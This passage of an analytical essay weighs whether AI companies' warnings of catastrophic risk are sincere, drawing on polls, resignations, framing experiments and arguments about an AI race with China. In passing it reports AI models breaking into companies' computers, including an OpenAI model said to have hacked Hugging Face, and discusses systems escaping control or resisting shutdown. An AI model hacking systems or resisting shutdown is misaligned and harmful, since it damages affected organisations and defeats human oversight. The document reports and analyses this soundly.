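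The charge is based on the fact that safety laws can burden small companies more than large ones. If a law requires tests that cost $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million spends half of its revenue. The large company might welcome the law even if the tests achieved nothing, but it can also benefit when the danger is real. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that bootleggers and Baptists both supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because the bans removed their competition.

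Whether a particular law works this way depends on whom it covers. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a few weeks before Sacks's attack. That law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, far more than the start-ups Sacks was defending earn. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill is better evidence for the critics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law. A single national rule would spare Anthropic a good deal of trouble, but it would do the same for start-ups. Anthropic's wish to override state laws also fits poorly with Sacks's claim that it was responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy."

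Sacks and Huang also have financial interests. Venture capitalists profit from lightly regulated start-ups, and Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies expand faster. A listener who discounts Anthropic's warning because of the company's interests should discount their reassurances for the same reason.

Of the three charges, regulatory capture is the least relevant to whether the danger is real. A sprinkler manufacturer may lobby for compulsory sprinklers purely for profit, but the risk of fire is still real.

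### Warnings older than the companies

Alexander's best evidence is what Dario Amodei said before he had a product to sell. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei discussed the risks of superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the subject. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he worried that competing developers would neglect safety and hoped that they could learn to cooperate. Early in 2015, some months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman also wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

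In 2017, Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer whom Amodei had hired, proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley told *The New Yorker*, which Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, couldn't see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how to raise more money. If Hedley remembers correctly, Brockman saw no business advantage in the remedy, which critics now describe as a commercial scheme.

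Amodei already believed in the danger in 2013, eight years before he and others founded Anthropic, so his interest in the company cannot have caused that belief. This is good evidence against the claim that he made the danger up. His interests could still influence how often he raises the subject, how near he thinks the danger is, and above all who he thinks can safely build the technology. That last question matters most to Anthropic, and a person can sincerely reach an answer to it that suits their interests.

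AI companies' recent warnings grew louder in the months before two enormous share sales, but also in the months after AI models began breaking into other companies' computers. The companies' financial motive to warn and the evidence of danger grew at the same time, so the timing alone can't show which one made the warnings louder.

Amodei's early sincerity doesn't rule out a knowledge bias either, since he was debating superintelligence in 2013 with people who already feared it. The same test should apply to everyone. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, but he was dismissing these fears long before he had that company. If a long record shows that Amodei didn't invent his view, the same is true of LeCun, and a listener still has to decide which of them is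 right.

### Researchers without a product to sell

Alexander relies on a 2024 survey for the views of people outside the companies. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

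These numbers make it hard to argue that only people with something to sell are worried. They don't quite establish Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are just as concerned as insiders. Showing that would require separate figures for the two groups.

The respondents also chose to take part. In the 2023 round of the same survey, roughly 15% of the researchers invited replied. If the 2024 rate was similar, about 8% of everyone invited put the chance at 10% or more, and we don't know how the 85% who didn't reply would have answered. People who worry about AI may be more likely to complete a survey about its future, but so may people who find that worry irritating. The wording of the question also affected the answers. In 2023, the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on which version they saw. Writing papers about machine learning also doesn't make researchers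 especially skilled at forecasting what society will do with it.

Warnings from Hinton and Bengio carry more weight than those of an anonymous majority because the two men's circumstances are public. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, which is true of Hinton only from 2023, when he resigned after a decade at Google. Since then he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Both men are known for inventing the methods they now warn about, so professional pride should make them reluctant to warn. By the augmentation principle, that makes their warnings more persuasive. They could still be wrong, and LeCun, who won the same prize for the same work, disagrees with them.

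### Staff who left

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars by leaving Anthropic two years later. Coxon's departure drew particular attention because, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed, Anthropic has made responsible development a core part of its identity. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier resignations of this kind had mostly involved OpenAI.

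Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is a good example of a costly signal. He knew in advance exactly what he stood to lose, and he could have avoided the loss by signing. His expectation of that loss makes the signal credible, whether or not he eventually incurred it. Coxon's sacrifice is harder to measure. Employees who leave a company normally lose the shares they have not yet earned and keep the rest. If Coxon kept any Anthropic shares, they would give him a financial reason to stay quiet about the company, so his speaking out would also be evidence of his sincerity.

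City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that more than 1,000 AI workers, including Amodei, backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. By late July the statement, called *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic and 62 at Meta. An Anthropic employee takes little risk by signing the same statement as the chief executive, though the 267 people who signed anonymously presumably thought signing was risky.

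Critics can discount the people who leave by pointing to their new employers. Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit that warns about AI, so his work now depends on the danger being serious, and Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" suggests that warning has become a business with its own jobs and donors. Critics can reasonably suspect this motive in someone who has worked at such an organisation for years, but it explains the decision to leave less well, because people who want money rarely give up shares in a leading AI company to run a charity. Prestige explains that decision better, because a resignation that makes headlines brings a large audience, and some people would give up a lot of money for that.

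The objection that these warnings reflect ideology is more damaging. Many of the researchers who resign share friends and reading, and some belonged to circles that expected catastrophe long before modern AI existed. If their shared outlook is mistaken, ten sincere resignations are little more evidence of danger than one. Alexander mentions dozens of departures over safety, but the companies employ thousands of people, and those who stay don't usually announce it. They may be less worried, or they may think they can do more good from inside.

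Coxon's allegation was narrower than many headlines implied. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he does not think Anthropic is currently cutting corners on safety, but fears that competition will eventually push even a careful company into accepting more risk. His inside knowledge makes him a good witness to how Anthropic's staff think, though well-informed outsiders may know as much as he does about whether a race between companies will end in disaster.

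### What the public made of the warnings

The polling firm Public First carried out the Politico poll online between 13 and 15 September, starting the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. The Express Tribune and Landymore give these results, with voters grouped by their choice in the 2024 presidential election:

| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
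| Very small risk or none | 22% | not given | not given |
| Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| AI leaders who warn of extinction believe it | about half | not given | not given |
| Their warnings are marketing | 26% | not given | not given |

Trump and Harris voters differ only modestly in their views of AI risk. Most Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk even though the president had played such fears down, and the 17% of adults who called destruction "almost certain" were evenly split between the two camps. Harris voters preferred a pause by two to one, while Trump voters were nearly evenly divided. Landymore concludes that the parties agree about the threat but diverge on the response. The figures only weakly support that conclusion, because the parties are 10 points apart on the risk and 14 on the pause, and that four-point difference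 could easily be chance in groups of this size.

When asked whether the warnings were sincere, about a quarter of respondents chose neither answer. Serazio would object to the choice, since a warning can be both sincere and good for sales. The marketing answer also covered only the wish to make AI products look powerful or important. People who suspected that the companies wanted rules to hold back their competitors had no obvious option, so the 26% figure probably understates how many people doubt the companies' motives.

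Americans trust companies far less than these answers about sincerity might suggest. Gallup found that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans are the most trusting group, at 35%. Gallup asked about businesses in general, not just AI developers, but trust in the heads of AI companies is also low, as described earlier. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI.

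People can distrust AI companies and still believe their warnings without contradicting themselves. Distrust could even make the warnings more believable, while making the companies' proposed solutions less so. Tenants who distrust their landlord will still leave the building if he says the boiler may explode, because he would normally hide such a problem and his record of neglect makes an explosion more likely. But if he then recommends a new boiler sold by his brother, they will want their own engineer to look at it first. If people see AI companies in the same way, that would help explain the strong support for independent safety standards that Quinnipiac University found.

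The Politico figures show that some people judge the danger separately from the speaker. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk and only about half thought the leaders were sincere, at least one adult in eight saw the risk without being convinced of the leaders' sincerity. They may have been thinking of the July hacks, films or Hinton.

### Warning while still building

Critics also accuse the companies of ignoring their own warnings. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

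Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the Center's accusations that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and in February dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Sacks had accused the same company of stirring up too much regulation. Both accusations could be true if Anthropic supports strict rules for others and lenient ones for itself, but anyone arguing this has to show it clause by clause.

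The February change matters most for the credibility of the warnings. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute describes the original policy as a pledge to stop building if the technology outstripped the company's ability to control it. Under that pledge, a warning could have consequences for Anthropic itself, because a sufficiently dangerous model would have obliged it to halt even if its rivals carried on. Without the pledge, the company can warn of grave danger and keep working.

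Anthropic's leaders may believe their own warnings about AI even though they continue to build it. Coxon, who worked there, reports that the staff understand the stakes and think they must develop AI first because nobody else will act responsibly. Suppose they put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if a careless rival wins the race and at 15% if Anthropic does. By their own estimate, continuing to build would be the safer choice. It would also be safer if the figures were 2% and 1.5%, so their decision to build reveals very little about how dangerous they think AI is.

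The trouble with this defence is that every competitor can use it, and each will find it easy to believe that it is the safest developer. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the statement's signers, attacks the defence in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written under his pen name (So8res, 2026). He admits he has no confident answer about what is right in such a position, but argues that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. This is a fairer test of a company's sincerity than asking it to stop alone, though people could reasonably disagree about whether Amodei's call for a joint slowdown passes it.

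More than 1,000 people have signed the statement, including several winners of the highest prizes in mathematics and science. The signers are an unusually mixed group. Soares wants superintelligence stopped, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and now runs another AI firm, work in the same industry as Anthropic. Because the signers share so few motives, their agreement is fairly strong evidence of a gap between Anthropic's words and its conduct. It is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since someone who thinks the warnings are nonsense could sign the statement as readily as someone who thinks they are too mild.

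The charges of advertising and hypocrisy both damage trust in the company, but people should worry less about the danger if Anthropic is exaggerating to sell its product, and more if it is racing ahead with something it knows could kill them. Soares describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and the nearest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", although an executive using extinction to advertise his product would have had every reason to say yes.

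## How much the wording of a warning changes belief

The wording of a warning can affect people's beliefs even when they don't know who wrote it. Researchers measure this effect with survey experiments that name no speaker. The results also provide a baseline for messages about national rivalry, because we can't call a geopolitical frame powerful without knowing how much ordinary rewording changes people's beliefs.

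### One sentence or a whole article

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested the effect of adding a single sentence to a definition of AI. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,936 US adults, who all read a short definition. One group read only this definition. A second also read that, according to some, AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). A third instead read that, according to some, AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A fourth read both sentences. Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, which gave a support score from 0 to 4.

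The average score was 2.59 with the progress sentence, 2.50 with no sentence and 2.41 with the Pandora's box sentence. Only the difference between the progress and Pandora's box sentences was statistically significant.

Bingaman and colleagues put that gap at 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). Suppose the progress group's scores form a bell curve, and the 50 in every 100 people who score above its midpoint count as supporters. Lowering every score by 0.17 standard deviations would leave about 43 above that same point. The difference in actual answers about developing AI was smaller. Support was 59% with the progress sentence, 58% with no sentence and 55% with the Pandora's box sentence, so mentioning the end of humanity lowered support by 3 percentage points compared with saying nothing. These are net figures, so a drop of 3 in 100 could mean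 that 8 people stopped supporting AI development and 5 started.

Some participants also saw pictures of household assistants such as Siri, friendly-looking robots, or film villains such as the Terminator. The pictures had no clear effect on their own. Support was lowest (2.22) when the villains accompanied the Pandora's box sentence and highest (2.70) when the household assistants accompanied the progress sentence. Chance could explain much of this gap, since it would typically put about 0.3 points between the highest and lowest of the sixteen groups, which had about 120 people each.

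A longer text can change beliefs much more. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans took part in an experiment. Some read a 405-word mock news article about AI's risks, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write. Others read a similar article about its benefits, and a control group read neither. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks worsened expectations of AI's effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, while the article about benefits improved them by 0.40.

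Support for developing AI fell by 0.67 points among those who read about the risks. If answers had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which would be normal for such a scale, the drop is equivalent to about 15 people in 100 changing sides. The true effect may be somewhat smaller because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so its most hurried members stayed in the sample.

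A text can change an opinion by shifting emphasis or by adding information. Suppose a person's opinion of AI is a weighted average:

opinion = (weight on benefits × value of benefits) + (weight on dangers × value of dangers).

Someone who scores the benefits at +3 and the dangers at −4, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, has an opinion of +0.2, slightly in favour. A frame that only changes the emphasis might swap the weights, which gives −1.2. A new fact might leave the weights alone but worsen the danger score to −6, which gives −0.6. Bingaman and colleagues' sentences could do little except change the weights, since most people already know the idea of menacing machines from films. The articles probably changed both the weights and the scores, which may be why they had a larger effect. If so, some of what researchers call a framing effect is ordinary learning.

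### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of the AI companies say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Two experiments recruited Americans, and the third recruited both Americans and Britons. Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, either all about catastrophe, all about present harms or all about benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not style.

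The catastrophe headlines raised people's average rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 equals 28 people in 100 moving up one point while everyone else stays put. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31, but after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, they could not rule out that this was chance.

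The three experiments showed no consistent sign that catastrophe headlines distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first, the headlines even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this drop.

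This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make the public complacent about bias or misinformation. But it doesn't refute the critics' complaint about lawmakers' attention, because participants could rate every danger highly, while lawmakers don't have time to prioritize them all.

It is also unclear how seriously participants took the idea of catastrophe. They rated its impact, if it happened, about the same as that of AI's immediate harms, which is odd if they were picturing human extinction. The capability question asked how likely AI was to cause a harm "or be capable of causing" it, so someone could give a higher rating without expecting the harm to occur. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this problem and added separate questions on likelihood and impact to the later experiments.

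### Why extinction can raise belief and still finish last

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about extinction messages. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, a method called maximum difference scaling.

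Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and those about existential risk came last overall. The abstract overstates this last result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and fifth in some other groups.

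A ranking like this only compares the 18 messages with each other, so it can't show whether each one made people more willing to act. Hoes and Gilardi had a control group, so they could tell whether extinction headlines had any effect. Someone could read about extinction, think AI more dangerous than before, and still find a message about jobs more compelling.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but they asked participants to choose the best of four sentences, which is quite different from doing either. Their focus groups also give reason to doubt that the winning theme would prompt such action. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

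They give three possible reasons why extinction did poorly: people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test can't distinguish among these or rule out the simpler possibility that many respondents think extinction unlikely. The third reason has some outside support. Bingaman and colleagues cite nanotechnology research suggesting that frames work better when they name risks to individuals instead of broad risks to society.

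Campaigners can combine several themes. *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) advises them to start with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then discuss the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, before raising threats to humanity and finally specific regulations. This may well be good advice, but showing that the order matters would require giving a second group the same arguments in a different order.

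### Wording that calms people down

A message that promotes one warning can weaken another. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is a guide for advocates concerned about biased AI in areas such as policing and health care. It recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and lacks human awareness. In discussion groups and interviews, this definition seemed to reassure some people who had thought AI might one day take over. The institute welcomes that because it wants people to see AI as a tool that humans control.

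Someone warning about loss of control would count it as a failure if the definition reassured people. The definition doesn't justify that reassurance either, since a system could break into computers or resist being switched off without being aware of anything. The evidence that the definition calms people is also limited, because it comes mainly from conversations with small groups.

FrameWorks Institute tested other messages on a much larger scale, with 7,867 US adults in three survey experiments. It says it ran them between July 2022 and March 2023, so many of the respondents had little or no experience of chatbots. The messages it recommends changed agreement with statements about AI by roughly 2% to 7%. For example, agreement that AI doesn't need humans fell by about 4% to 6% when the message explained how many people it takes to build and run an AI system.

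Some of these effects may be due to chance. The third survey compared 14 messages with a control group. Even if none of them worked, there would be about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) that at least one would pass the usual 5% test on any given outcome, assuming the comparisons are independent. Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, but FrameWorks Institute used the ordinary 5% threshold and also considered weaker results when looking for patterns.

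### Belief moves further than support for regulation

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) measured the beliefs and policy views of 2,142 Americans. Some read a short text about how AI can save energy, others read about how much energy it consumes, and a control group read neither. On a scale from −100 to 100, the text about energy consumption lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29.4 points, and the text about energy savings raised them by 20.5. The text about consumption raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length.

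The experiments used scales of different lengths, so the table gives each shift as a percentage of the scale's full range. Each shift is relative to people who saw no such text.

| Wording | What people rated | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence mentioning the end of humanity (Bingaman and colleagues) | Support for AI | 2%, within chance |
| Five headlines about catastrophe (Hoes and Gilardi) | AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 3–7% |
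| A 405-word article on risks | AI's effect on jobs, health care and other areas of life | 13% |
| The same article | Importance of federal regulation | 4% |
| A short text on energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's effect on the environment | 15% |
| The same text | Support for regulating AI companies | 3% |

Two experiments measured both belief and support for regulation, and in them belief moved about four or five times as far. Compared with these results, a shift of 10% of the scale in response to a message about national rivalry would be ordinary for belief but unusually large for support for regulation.

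Support for a policy can move further when the message is about that policy. Brodeur and colleagues' positive text, which described AI making buildings more efficient, raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, or 8% of the scale. A master's student at Oxford found something similar in an experiment on extinction warnings with 1,200 Americans. A frightening version raised perceived risk the most, but a hopeful one increased support for regulation more, partly by persuading people that regulation could work. The frightening version had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. So a speaker who wants a particular law probably has to explain why it would help rather than rely on alarm.

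### Varying the speaker as well as the words

Brodeur and colleagues also varied the speaker, attributing each text to either a scientist or a journalist. This made almost no difference. The negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 28.4 points when it was attributed to a scientist and by 30.4 when it was attributed to a journalist. Only people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge clearly depended on the speaker, and with so many outcomes measured, one such result could easily be chance.

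The speaker may still matter. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions rested on the same expertise, and neither speaker had an obvious motive to mislead. A warning from an AI executive or a rival government would be a much harder test of whether the speaker matters. *The hype effect* describes another experiment that varied both content and source, using news videos about self-driving cars and finance, but it measured the credibility of scientists and journalists rather than belief in a danger.

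No published experiment appears to vary both the wording and the speaker of a warning about catastrophic AI risk. We therefore don't know whether an executive, or a scientist, loses more credibility by talking about extinction than by talking about jobs.

Such an experiment would need to be large. Suppose researchers divide 4,000 people equally among four versions of a warning, with two speakers and two wordings. The margin of error on the difference between the speakers is about 3 percentage points. The margin on how much the effect of the wording differs between speakers is about 6 points, because that estimate combines the uncertainty of two comparisons, each using half the people. Cutting it to 3 points would take 16,000 people.

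### From a survey screen to public opinion

Participants in these experiments read more attentively than most people who come across a warning in the news. FrameWorks Institute kept each message in its surveys on the screen for at least 30 seconds, and Brodeur and colleagues excluded inattentive participants. If an article changes the minds of 15 readers in 100 but only a tenth of the public reads it, it changes the minds of 1.5 people in 100 overall. But people may hear a real warning dozens of times, and experiments with a single exposure can't measure the effect of repetition.

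All the experiments in the table measured opinions immediately after people read the text, so they don't show how long the effects last. A change in emphasis probably fades fastest, because the next news story may bring different considerations to mind. The effect of a new fact could last as long as people remember it. In the Yale experiment on Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, the advantage of a trusted source disappeared within four weeks, but the effect of wording may not fade at the same rate.

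Outside a survey, people also hear arguments against warnings. In Bingaman and colleagues' study, participants who read both sentences had an average support score of 2.55, close to the 2.50 of those who read neither. AI Impacts, a research group, tested arguments for AI risk on about 570 people. According to PulseAugur's automated summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, people who also saw counterarguments lowered their estimate of the risk more often than they raised it. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3%.

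A longer discussion may do more, at least for people new to the subject. The Harvard book talk in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lasted about an hour, including a moderator's objections and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the topic raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. These groups are tiny and the study had no comparison group, but we'd expect this pattern if an argument mainly persuades people who haven't heard it before.

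Several of these researchers also want the public to reach a particular view. Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, co-wrote the analysis of its effect. Trippenbach and colleagues want to build a public movement for AI regulation, and had psychological reasons to expect extinction messages to fail. But they also write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act. The poor result for such warnings is a little more believable because it goes against their own experience. The risk of bias is greatest when researchers can choose among many results after seeing them. Hoes and Gilardi, and Brodeur and colleagues, reduced this risk by registering their hypotheses in advance.

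## What happens when AI risk is framed as a contest between nations

A speaker can warn that an AI system threatens everyone, that it threatens one country, or that one country will use it against another. The evidence may be the same each time. Suppose outside laboratories have shown that a new kind of AI system can break into the computers that run power stations. A speaker could turn that result into any of these warnings:

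| Version | Warning |
|---|---|
| Danger to humanity | AI systems may soon be able to shut down power grids, and nobody knows how to keep such systems under control. People everywhere could lose electricity and water. Developers should slow down until independent experts can show that the systems are safe. |
| Danger to the nation | AI systems may soon be able to shut down America's power grid. Americans could lose electricity and water. The government should test such systems before release and protect the grid against them. |
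| Danger from a rival | China may soon have AI systems that can shut down America's power grid. Americans could lose electricity and water. America must build stronger systems first. |

Describing AI as a threat to the nation rather than to humanity can make the danger seem more urgent, because it becomes some official's responsibility. The United States has whole departments for protecting its infrastructure, but no official is responsible for humanity. Having a rival also adds time pressure, since the country must act before the rival does. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, who told Congress in 2023 that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" within two or three years.

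Framing AI risk as a contest between nations presents the danger as coming from whoever owns the technology rather than from the technology itself. When the warning is about a risk to all of humanity, an American system is as worrying as a Chinese one, since either could escape control. A warning about China instead presents the Chinese system as the threat and the American system as the defence, and leaves out the risk of losing control of either. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) suggests that many Americans already think this way. In a survey of 2,000 people, 72% rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10. People who said they knew AI well were no more or less concerned than those who didn't, which RAND takes as a sign that the worry is more about China than about AI.

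Framing AI risk as a contest between nations changes the remedy from restraint to speed. Building AI slowly helps if the systems themselves are dangerous, but it makes matters worse if the danger is that China will have them first. *People around the world see a winner on AI* quotes David Sacks using this argument in 2026 against a clearance process for AI models like the one for new drugs. With "an FDA for AI", he told Fox Business, "we could lose this AI race to China". In his 2023 testimony, Amodei both warned about AI's dangers and argued for speed, saying that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries with different values. Three years later, he called for the leading US companies to slow down together.

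Framing AI risk as a contest between nations may also change how listeners see the speaker. Someone who asks developers to slow down can seem prudent to a listener thinking about humanity but disloyal to one thinking about China. In the discounting formula, the second listener raises q, the chance that the speaker would say this whatever the facts, because they suspect the speaker's loyalties rather than a financial motive. Talk of rivalry can also disguise a vested interest as patriotism. Abiri recounts that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing with notes about how breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. That may have been true, but as Facebook's chief executive he had reason to want senators to believe it either way.

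Some American readers might discount *Mutually Assured Deregulation* because Abiri, who wrote it, teaches law at Peking University. They would have some reason to be cautious about its conclusions, but very little reason to doubt its quotations, most of which come from public American records.

### When believing a warning is a reason to hurry

People can accept every word of a warning about AI and still conclude that their country should speed up. A simple example shows why.

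Suppose two countries are building advanced AI. Each country's system has a 4% chance of escaping control if the country is careful and a 10% chance if it hurries, and an escape harms both countries. Each country also fears domination by the other. It puts the chance of that at 10% if both go at the same speed, 20% if only the other hurries, and 2% if only it hurries. Adding the three chances, and ignoring any overlap, gives one country's total risk of disaster:

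| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **We are careful** | 4 + 4 + 10 = 18% | 4 + 10 + 20 = 34% |
| **We hurry** | 10 + 4 + 2 = 16% | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30% |

Hurrying lowers our own risk by 2 percentage points if the rival is careful and by 4 if it isn't. The rival faces the same numbers, so both hurry and each ends up with a 30% risk, instead of the 18% each would have had if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would gain from an agreement to be careful, provided that each could check that the other was keeping it.

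The result depends on how dangerous hurrying is. Here, it adds 6 percentage points to the chance that our own system escapes and takes 8 or 10 off the chance of domination. If it added more than 10, we should slow down even if the rival refused to. So two equally patriotic people can disagree about racing if one thinks AI is much harder to control than the other does, and calling the more cautious one naive about China doesn't address that disagreement.

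Another assumption in the example is that hurrying produces a useful lead. Abiri doubts this, citing figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that fast, speed does little to prevent domination and mostly makes accidents more likely. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself could reply that a lead of a few months would be decisive. Opinions about China can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how the technology will develop.

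### Securitisation

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes **securitisation**, the political process of turning an issue into an emergency. Someone, usually a leader or official, declares an existential threat to something the audience values, such as a state or a way of life (the "referent object"). The speaker then asks for emergency measures that ordinary political rules would not allow. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it, so it can succeed for an imaginary danger and fail for a real one.

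The humanity version of the warning about power grids is used to argue for a slowdown to protect the human race, while the rival version is used to argue for a faster programme, often with exemptions from rules, to protect the United States. Campaigners who warn of extinction and ask for an international ban are therefore also trying to securitise AI, so they can't object to the race frame merely because it treats AI as an emergency. They disagree with its supporters about whose survival is at stake and what would protect it.

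People may need little prompting to see an economic issue as a security matter. In early results from a survey experiment on trade, news that China was closing the power gap with the United States had the largest effect. But just mentioning the economic drawbacks of trade could make people see it as a security problem, even when the trading partner was Canada.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), separated the dangers of an actual AI race from the dangers of talking about one. They argued that even if no race exists, talk of one can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make countries less willing to work together. Such talk could therefore help start a race.

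Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds it across American politics. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state laws could undermine national security. Anthropic, in its own submission, asked the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment. The AI Now Institute finds that companies and security officials have also used the race with China to resist privacy and competition rules, which have little to do with how dangerous AI is.

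Chinese leaders use the frame too. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. That year the government dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules for generative AI, though it kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri reads this as a milder form of the same sacrifice, but admits the evidence is more circumstantial because Chinese officials deliberate in private.

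This is good evidence that politicians and companies use the race as an argument against regulation, but weaker evidence that the argument changes what governments do, because many of the people who use it already disliked regulation. In 2025, Congress declined to enact a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, even though the moratorium's supporters had warned of losing to China, and California passed an AI law, SB 53. Both cases count against Abiri's claim that the argument is "nearly irresistible".

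Rivalry between nations does not require lower safety standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) give the example of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs and supported President Truman's decision to use them on Japan. Starr helped create formal risk analysis for nuclear power during the arms race with the Soviet Union, and proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year for every million people exposed. A power station that melts down doesn't make a country stronger, and Khlaaf and West argue that the same is true of unreliable AI in military equipment.

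### The case for mentioning a rival

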